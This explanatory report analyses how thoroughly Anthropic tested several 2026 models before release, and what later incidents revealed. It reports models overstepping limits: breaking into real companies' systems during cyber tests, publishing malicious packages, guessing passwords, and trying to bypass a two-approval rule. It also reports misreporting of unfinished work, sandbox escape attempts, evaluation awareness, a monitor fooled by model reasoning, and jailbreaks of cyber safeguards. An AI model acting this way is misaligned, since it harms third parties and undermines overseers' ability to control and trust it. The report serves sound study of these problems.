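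Anthropic acknowledges competitive pressure in general terms. In *When AI builds itself*, it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is narrower than the industry-wide pause that Fortune described the paper as urging. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who is in the lead. It therefore had a stated reason to keep releasing models while its rivals did, even though it thought a slower pace would probably be good for the world.

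Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 early with overly broad safeguards is the clearest evidence of haste, but it does not imply that the company also cut short its tests of the model.

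## What was tested before each release, and what was left out

Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 much more thoroughly than it tested Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. For the June model, it recruited biologists and chemists, gave METR access and ran a public contest to break the safeguards. For the two later models, it ran only automated tests of biological risk, because it judged that neither was more capable than Mythos 5. That judgment is easy to accept for Sonnet 5 but debatable for Opus 5, which matched or beat Mythos 5 on many of the same tests.

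The table compares the tests of dangerous abilities and cyber safeguards reported in the three system cards. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model. An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's work on a task.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry tests with people | Expert red-teaming, two uplift trials, one 16-hour exercise | None | None |
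| Automated biology tests | Five | Five | Five |
| Automated cyber tests | Four | Four | Five |
| Outside testers of cyber safeguards | Public contest, about 1,000 hours; Trajectory Labs, at least 10 days; 10a Labs, about 20 hours; others without stated hours | None listed | Trajectory Labs, about 100 hours; 10a Labs, about 16 hours; Gray Swan, automated attacks |
| UK AISI | Cyber ability, cyber safeguards, behavior | None listed | Cyber ability, behavior |
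| METR | 38 software tasks and one research task | None listed | None listed |
| Version tested | Final by default; an earlier snapshot for most tests with people, UK AISI's cyber ability tests and METR's tests | Final by default; several snapshots for biology | Final by default; several snapshots for biology, an earlier one for AI research, cyber safeguards and UK AISI's cyber ability tests |

All three cards also cover similar routine safety tests, on subjects such as child safety, self-harm, political bias and hijacking by outsiders. They differ most in their tests for catastrophic risks.

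### The thresholds and the rule for lighter testing

The RSP has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of these weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model passes this threshold, so it protects its recent models as if they do. Further CB-1 test results therefore rarely change what the company does.

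CB-2 concerns new types of weapon, where the main barrier is a shortage of experts. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could complete the whole project, from design to use, with the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. CB-2 was the threshold that was in real doubt during the summer.

A third threshold covers automated AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress.

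Anthropic normally bases its decisions on automated tests, uplift trials, red-teaming by outside experts and other outside assessments. If a model does not advance the capability frontier, the company may leave out the most laborious of these, which it says are then "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment".

The reasoning behind the rule is that Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the new model is no more capable, so the new model is below the threshold too. This argument is valid, and it saves a lot of expert time when the new model is clearly weaker. But the conclusion is only as certain as the two premises together. If Mythos 5 was a close call, even a small error in comparing the two models could matter.

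### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic could not use this shortcut for Mythos 5, the most capable model it had trained, so it tested the model with people as well as with automated tasks.

In the biology uplift trial, five teams worked through a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced language model user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In the chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, but with ten participants, one or two unusually good or bad chemists could change the result a lot.

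The most worrying result came from an exercise in which six two-person teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models, and three of the six biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

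The sample was small, with three teams on each side, and the time saving is an estimate because every team had the model. But the exercise came close to testing CB-2 directly, because it measured whether a model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. Anthropic called it the strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities from any single evaluation.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold but close to it, and that this was "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams, and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. The main reasons for placing it below the threshold were that it rarely had original ideas and had poor strategic judgment. It sometimes carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them.

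#### What short tests can miss

Anthropic gives less weight to impressive results from short tests. It argues that models usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks, and that getting the best science out of a model takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and often repeated attempts. Both points are reasonable, and Anthropic takes them as reasons to think the risk is lower than the scores suggest.

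If repeated attempts help, a team with six months might get more out of Mythos 5 than volunteers did in 16 hours. A short test can therefore underestimate what a patient user would achieve, as well as overestimate what a careless one would. Anthropic also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so the graders' high marks are opinions about written plans.

Most of the testing with people used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which lacked the usual training against harm. The 16-hour exercise used the final Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the snapshot's dangerous abilities to be similar to those of the final model but did not compare the two directly. On a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, the snapshot still showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming. Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

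#### METR's quick test and Anthropic's own use

METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This judgment relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information.

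METR's findings are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, as Anthropic says. But METR described its evaluation as preliminary, so the findings add less confidence than the phrase "external testing" in the card's summary might suggest.

Anthropic's main evidence on automated research was its own daily use of the model. It sampled 886 uses of a nearly final version and had Claude look for mistakes a competent employee would not make. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those nine, a code change needed two approvals because an AI had written it. The model tried to list a human as the author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it.

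These examples are better evidence than a benchmark score because they come from real work and show why the model needed supervision on a research project. Benchmarks were even less useful than for Opus 4.6, because Mythos 5 exceeded the highest human thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's automated research tasks.

#### Tests of the cyber safeguards

Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards, so the time outsiders had to attack them mattered. UK AISI received the final launch version and within a few hours found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days it had extended the jailbreak to tasks with several steps, though it could not reliably get the model through a complete long task. It was still improving the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5.

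UK AISI called its findings "interim results from a compressed testing window". It warned against using the time it took to compare Fable 5's safeguards with others, because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. Anthropic launched the model while government testers were still making progress against its safeguards, which is the clearest sign in the three cards that a release date limited a test.

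The other results were more reassuring. By 5 June the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. None of the 2,000 submissions to a smaller private contest was a successful jailbreak. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

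The 1,000 hours average about 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts must have been brief. The public participants attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and only the private contest used Fable 5. Anthropic adds that participants could not automate their attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point after a block, both of which a serious attacker would do. Trajectory Labs, a contracted tester, spent five days adapting one successful jailbreak to the launch version and about five more looking for a universal one without success. It also worked mostly on the Opus 4.8 variant.

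#### A problem that Anthropic fixed with instructions

The routine tests also showed a weakness in how Fable 5 handled long conversations about suicide and self-harm. On the API, it responded appropriately throughout in 58% of test conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. In Anthropic's app, where the model receives extra instructions, the figure was 96%. Anthropic updated those instructions before launch but put off fixing the problem through training until future models.

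This fixed the problem quickly and effectively for people using the app. Developers on the API don't get those instructions automatically, so an outside company building a companionship or health product would have to write its own.

### Sonnet 5

For Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran the five automated biology tests but no trials with people. It also did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons, relying instead on existing monitoring and on classifiers that block the most dangerous chemical content.

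The lighter testing of Sonnet 5 was well justified. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and 0.56 for Mythos 5. Human experts average 0.221, so 0.45 is a high score, but older models on the market already did as well. Sonnet 5 was also weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated research test, and its cyber results were far lower. It is hard to imagine that the tests were wrong by enough for Sonnet 5 to be the more capable model.

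Anthropic also did not run a new staff survey on automated research or calculate its capability index for the model. The card has no section on tests by UK AISI or METR, but it includes outside red-teaming on hijacking.

Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), gives a more favorable impression of the model's behavior than the system card does. The post says Sonnet 5 misbehaves less than Sonnet 4.6. The card reports the same improvement but adds that Sonnet 5 behaves less well than recent Opus and Mythos-class models. Many people would have wanted to see that comparison, since Sonnet 5 became the default for free users.

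### Opus 5

Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same reduced set of biology tests. It says it ran no expert red-teaming sessions, uplift trials or other resource-intensive evaluations with human participants in this area. It also did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming. It ran the automated biology tests on several snapshots of the model, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score from any of them.

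Outside groups tested the cyber safeguards on an earlier snapshot. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the example tasks, using a technique that Anthropic did not expect to work easily on the others. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker 150 times per task without success.

The two contracted companies spent about as long on Opus 5 as they had on Fable 5's safeguards. Trajectory Labs' two five-day efforts in June come to about 80 hours at eight hours a day, and 10a Labs spent about 20 hours. But Opus 5 did not get a new public contest, and its card describes no attack on the safeguards by UK AISI.

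UK AISI tested the cyber abilities of early Opus 5 checkpoints, as well as the model's behavior. The model's card lists no METR evaluation, although Anthropic considered Opus 5 about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, which METR had tested. In September, METR did test Fable 5.1, and Anthropic reported external testing of Opus 5.5's research ability.

Before Opus 5 was released, automated monitoring checked how it behaved when Anthropic's staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model tried to get around a safety classifier or a network restriction or, more rarely, to gain improper access to a service. In one case, an earlier snapshot accidentally lost access to a service and tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its task and had no goal of its own.

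### Whether Opus 5 was a frontier model

The system card contains evidence for both answers.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.77 and 0.91 | 0.80 and 0.87 |
| DNA screening test (out of 10) | 2 | 7 |
| Anthropic's capability index | 161.3 | 162.1 |
| ExploitBench (complete exploits) | 132 | 99 |
| Firefox 147 (working exploits) | 88.4% | 52.4% |
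| OSS-Fuzz (targets with the top grade) | 13 | 4 |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage cyber operations) | 47.0% | 33.7% |
| UK AISI's undefended company network | 6 of 10 attempts | 8 of 10 attempts |
| UK AISI's hardened network (furthest step of 23) | 21 | 22 |
| Protein-design trial (runs completed) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

#### The overall index

Anthropic's capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, using Epoch AI's method with Anthropic's own data. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest Anthropic had measured, but its 95% interval (158.0 to 167.3) overlaps with Mythos 5's (157.3 to 165.4), and Anthropic rightly calls the two statistically indistinguishable.

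A tie on the index supports the claim that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, but it does not justify treating Opus 5 as an ordinary lower-tier model. Opus 5 was above the long-term trend, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which Anthropic had also called non-frontier models, were not. The card says that Opus 5 "sits at the frontier" in AI research. Anthropic's rule allows lighter testing for models that do not push the frontier, so a model that only reaches it qualifies. That reading is sensible when the comparison is precise, but the intervals here are about nine points wide.

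Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 looks generally ahead on the individual research tests. Opus 5 did better at speeding up low-level code and training a simulated four-legged robot, but worse at forecasting and at building a compiler. On a new, harder version of the task of speeding up AI training, Opus 5 averaged a 14.2-fold speedup and Mythos 5 averaged 8.4-fold.

#### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's strongest evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 is that it was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks. It was almost as good at finding flaws in the OSS-Fuzz test, with some success on 79.4% of targets, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5. The gap in producing attacks appears in several tests, with 250 attempts per model on Firefox alone, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

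The Opus 5 card seems to contain an error in the OSS-Fuzz result for an older model, Opus 4.8. It reports that Opus 4.8 had some success on 38.5% of targets, while the Fable 5 card reports 61.5%. The figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them is probably the share of failures. The discrepancy affects how much Opus 5 appears to have improved on Opus 4.8, but not how it compares with Mythos 5.

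UK AISI concluded that Opus 5 "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview" on its cyber tests, which simulate attacks on small networks and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. On a hardened network, Opus 5 got one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On a simulated industrial control system, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but did not finish.

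The two sets of results are compatible. UK AISI's networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so attacking them takes persistence and planning more than the ability to write difficult new exploits. Opus 5 was apparently about as dangerous as Mythos 5 against a badly protected small company and less dangerous against well-maintained software. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so neither model's result shows that it could defeat an alert security team.

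The disagreement has limited practical importance because Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, rather than relying on Opus 5 being weak.

#### Biology

In biology, Anthropic depended much more on that judgment. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of the automated tests, including one of designing RNA sequences and one of predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic acknowledges this, but still concludes that Opus 5 was behind, based on how the models handle longer, less defined work.

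The main example is the 24-hour protein-design project that Mythos 5 completed in its one run and Opus 5 did not complete in either of two. The project tests a relevant ability, since a real weapons program would also be long and open-ended. But with only three runs, the result could easily be luck. If the two models were equally good and exactly one run succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run.

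The Opus 5 runs also used an early snapshot, which Anthropic later trained further. Both runs failed because the model got stuck checking its own work. Early users saw this problem most often at higher effort, and the runs used high and max effort. Better instructions might also have reduced the problem. Running the final model at medium effort would have been a fairer test of what a determined user could get from it.

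Anthropic had seen similar loops in other trials. It also had some evidence from a larger test, a version of the RNA test that gave models a day and the results of earlier attempts. The model did worse there than Mythos 5 on all but one measure, though the difference was small. This test had eight attempts per model, so it is more reliable than the protein trial.

Mythos 5 was more likely than not better at long biology projects, but the evidence does not establish a large or certain difference, and Anthropic had called Mythos 5 itself a close call. Both premises of the argument for lighter testing were therefore weak in biology, the one field where Anthropic used the argument to skip trials with people.

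The judgment also affected what customers could do, because Opus 5 got only the narrower biology protections of Opus 4.8, not Fable 5's block on most biology requests. If Opus 5 was as capable as Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the public in July much of what it had restricted in June. Anthropic used Fable 5's expanded safeguards for its next Opus model, Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology. It may have done so simply because Opus 5.5 was a stronger model, but the same safeguards would also have been defensible for Opus 5.

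### Models that notice they are being tested

More testing time would not solve every problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, mainly weakens tests of behavior, such as whether a model deceives its users. It could also weaken tests of ability if a model deliberately did badly, which is called sandbagging.

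All three models showed awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned being tested more often than earlier models did, and it did not always say so when it had noticed. Sonnet 5 also mentioned being tested significantly more often than prior models, and Anthropic could largely distinguish tests from real use by the model's internal activity. This awareness seemed to have a modest effect on Sonnet 5's behavior. Opus 5's awareness was also elevated, but lower than in some other recent models.

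Anthropic responded to evaluation awareness mainly by making its tests harder for models to recognize. It built them from its own codebases and material from real work sessions, choosing moments when a model had a good opportunity to undermine the company. For Mythos 5, it also suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness and checked whether the model's behavior changed. Its monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging or long-term deception by Mythos 5 or Opus 5. On this basis, Anthropic thought it unlikely that evaluation awareness had significantly undermined its conclusions.

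That conclusion is fair for obvious misbehavior but weaker for rare misbehavior, because a model that behaves well in most real sessions could still act differently in unusual ones. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### How much time Anthropic had

The three cards give hours for some outside testers but no total testing time for any model. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, which limits its testing time to at most 12 weeks, counting from 1 May to the launch on 24 July. If the data runs to the end of May, the limit is just under eight weeks.

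This is an inference, and the real time was probably shorter. After training a model on its main body of text, Anthropic trains it further to be helpful and safe, and the final version can't be tested until that is done. Testers could start sooner on early snapshots, as UK AISI did, but those are less reliable guides to what customers received.

There is no similar limit for Fable 5, only signs that work continued until shortly before launch. The contest figures date from four days before release. In June, Anthropic reran one of its research tests on all recent models after finding that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the scores. The correction raised Mythos Preview's result by 43%. Anthropic therefore produced Mythos 5's score on this test at most eight days before launch. Finding and fixing the error is a sign of care, but the timing would have left little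 time to investigate an alarming score.

Twelve weeks or less could still be enough. Automated tests are fast, and Anthropic can run many at once. The longest biology tests give a model 24 hours, so a company with enough computers could finish eight attempts in a day or two. Anthropic also reused most of Fable 5's cyber safeguards for Opus 5, along with what it had learned from attacks on them. Its staff had been using the model every day, which can reveal faults no one thought to test for.

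These are good reasons to accept shorter testing of Opus 5's cyber safeguards and research abilities. Anthropic could not reuse all of the cyber check, because the first stage reads a model's internal activity and has to be trained separately for each model. But the contracted testers attacked the new combination for about as long as they had the old one, with similar results.

The same reasons are much weaker for biology. Anthropic's staff use Claude mainly for software and AI research, so their daily work gives little evidence about weapons. Anthropic did not reuse Fable 5's broad biology safeguards for Opus 5. On the automated tests, the only ones Anthropic ran in full, Opus 5 scored level with a model that was already near the border.

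Repeating the 16-hour exercise with Opus 5 would have addressed this directly. Recruiting biologists and grading their plans might have delayed the launch by some weeks, but Anthropic had already designed the task and found suitable graders for Mythos 5. Checking a close judgment would have been worth a delay of that length, especially as Fable 5 was already on sale and customers did not urgently need a second model of about the same ability.

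## July to December: what later evidence showed about the testing

Running the same tests for a few more weeks would probably not have revealed most of the problems found after the summer releases. Some of Anthropic's tests did not cover the situations in which a model misbehaved, and others had set-up errors that nobody noticed for months. Too little testing time is a plausible explanation in a few cases, most clearly in Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5.

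### Incidents during cybersecurity tests

On 30 July, six days after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). On 9 September, it added a fourth case and gave a fuller analysis (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

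In each case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The models ran without cyber safeguards, as is usual when Anthropic measures what a model can do.

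| Model | Time of incident | Public release | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 5 February | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | April to July | 16 April | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs |
| Mythos 5 | April to July | 9 June | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
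| Internal research model | April to July | – | Broke into one outside company's system, then stopped when it recognized that the target was real |

Neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 5 was involved. But Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, so ordinary customers were using the model involved in the most serious case, though with more safeguards.

Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and identified the three incidents on 24 July, the day it released Opus 5.

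Once Anthropic looked, it took about a day to find three incidents among 141,006 test runs, so a shortage of time does not explain why it had missed them for months. The company acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, and that checking the internet connections beforehand would have helped. The break-ins resulted from an error in test set-up, and a longer testing period would only have given the models more time on the open internet.

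### Anthropic's revised explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model in a test). It wrote that the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

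By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It now attributed the models' behavior to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

One experiment supports the change. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognize the real internet, but usually did not when that would have meant giving up its plan.

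In another experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the systems were real. Mythos 5 wrote more often that they might be real, but it was about as likely as before to go ahead with its plan. It gave up the plan only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that it had reached the public internet. The internal research model's decision to stop its attack also came to look less encouraging. The model usually continued when Anthropic replayed its run from various points, so the decision may have been luck.

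The models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July. This protects Fable 5's customers well, but Project Glasswing partners used Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, so the model's own judgment mattered more for them.

Anthropic made both of its July mistakes partly because it was rushing to disclose. Its search missed a set of transcripts, including the January incident, and in its analysis it took the models' stated beliefs at face value. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts later found no further cases of similar severity. Publishing within a week was still the better choice, because the affected organizations and other AI developers needed to know.

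### Why tests before release missed the behavior

Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Until then, it had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits. Another month of the existing tests would not have filled that gap.

The behavior was easy to find once Anthropic tested for it. Anthropic built a simulated exercise of this kind and recorded how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. In a separate set of coding tasks, it recorded how often models tried to escape their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in.

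| Model | Severely harmful action in the cyber exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in four out of five runs of the cyber exercise, so even a few dozen runs before June would have revealed a problem. But Anthropic had not thought of the test. Someone might have thought of it with more time, although the company had been running such exercises since February 2025 without doing so.

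A second AI system steered each exercise and tried to provoke bad behavior, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. With 150 runs per model, differences of less than about 10 percentage points could be due to chance, so Opus 5 was not clearly better or worse than Opus 4.8 in the cyber exercise. Anthropic's chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox at a higher rate than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely of its models to try.

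Anthropic could reasonably have held Opus 5 back on 24 July until it had run a test like this, since it had just found serious misbehavior in a related model. The results would probably not have stopped the release, because Opus 5 later did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures.

### The choice between two versions of Mythos 5

The strongest evidence that haste affected a model's behavior comes from Mythos 5's training. Anthropic trained one version with a few tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. It trained a second version without these tasks and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions.

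The second version behaved slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and the model still scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic had weak evidence that the extra tasks made the model lazy, and little evidence yet that they helped.

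Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. After the incidents, it took a copy of the model from partway through training and trained it with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. The extra training apparently reduced the problem but did not remove it.

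More time would probably have helped, because Anthropic could have run this experiment before choosing a version. But the existing tests were also unable to distinguish a small real decline from normal variation, and given that uncertainty, Anthropic chose the version people preferred to use. It has since said it will not accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models. That rule is sensible, but Anthropic needs tests that can detect such a compromise in order to apply it.

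### The UK AISI incident and the newer models

On 4 August, UK AISI, the government body that had also tested Fable 5's safeguards, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of AISI's cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection cannot explain this case. This makes Anthropic's original emphasis on misconfiguration harder to defend.

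XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Both Anthropic and UK AISI found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better in these tests because of better training or because they more often notice that they are being evaluated.

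Anthropic's own exercises cannot show which explanation is correct, and thousands more runs would only make the percentages more precise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that harms only simulated targets might be safe around real ones, or it might, like Mythos 5, mistake a real target for a fake one. Opus 5's biased reasoning fell during its training, from an average of about 4.4 to 1.7 on the same scale, which is some evidence for better training, but that measurement also comes from simulated scenarios.

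### METR's review of the July risk rating

In August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did not rate it higher because it thought that hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere was very unlikely, that the forms it knew of would do little harm, and that monitoring and other protections would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also listed the possibility that some misalignment appears only in particular situations and is harder to find than it expected. Mythos 5's behavior in an exercise it could not properly solve is a good example.

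METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, did not retest the models, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic read it.

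METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July. It agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

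METR's reason for agreeing affects whether its conclusion applies to later models. If models are safe because their training works, a similar model trained in the same way is probably safe too, but if they are safe because they are not yet capable enough to be dangerous, the argument weakens with every stronger model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 after the Risk Report's coverage ended on 15 July and before METR's review, so METR's agreement about July gives limited reassurance about the models customers were using by October.

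METR's argument also depends on knowing how capable the models are, and its quick test in June did not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. METR (2026) thought the model's progress was roughly in line with earlier trends, but with more time before release, METR could have written harder tasks. The lack of time explains this gap more clearly than it explains METR's doubts about misalignment.

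Those doubts concern methods that might miss a problem however long testers use them. METR (2026) had already questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were in its March review of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, because the model might recognize the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may simply teach models to do well on alignment benchmarks, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

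The Mythos 5 incident is a concrete example of weak monitoring. Anthropic's offline monitor, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It had accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated, so monitoring for longer would have made little difference. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions, it flagged about 50% of them.

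Anthropic also failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to the blog commentary on the Risk Report. After disclosing the gap, the company retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The error was in running a safeguard, so checking the safeguard regularly would have been a better remedy than testing each new model for longer.

### Criticism of the release process and Anthropic's replies

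When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, warned that the company's release process would no longer be adequate by the time of Opus 5. Later events partly support his warning. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without detecting the model's most serious behavioral problem, and it released Opus 5 without the biology trials with people that it had run for Mythos 5. But METR still judged the overall risk in July to be low, and no catastrophe followed.

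Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also points out two gaps in the process around Anthropic's Risk Report. The report's coverage ended before the release of Opus 5, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, had not requested an external review. A periodic report will always miss models released just after its cutoff. With launches three weeks apart, this happens more often, and readers have to rely more on the system card.

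By late October, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thought Anthropic could probably succeed if AI safety mainly requires careful operations, but that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that. The incidents include both kinds of problem. Anthropic can quickly fix an operational error such as an open internet connection, but it does not yet know how to build a test that a capable model cannot recognize.

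In the same article, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had written to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. He also complained that the latest version of the RSP dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. The second complaint bears more directly on testing, because a deadline is less likely to cut tests short if unfinished tests automatically delay the release.

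In a long reply, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, including the letter, but defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic had accepted large commercial costs for safety, citing its strict biology safeguards and its delay in releasing a Mythos-class model. Both examples are real, and they show that the company will sometimes give up revenue to prevent misuse. They are weaker evidence about its tests of how models behave, an area where it had recently chosen the more usable version of Mythos 5.

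Anthropic added tests modeled on the incidents, including an exercise with no permitted solution, and real-time monitors that halt a test or training run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. These measures should prevent a repeat of the summer's incidents, but Anthropic says that other gaps probably remain and that finding every failure before release is an unsolved problem.

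### METR staff inside Anthropic

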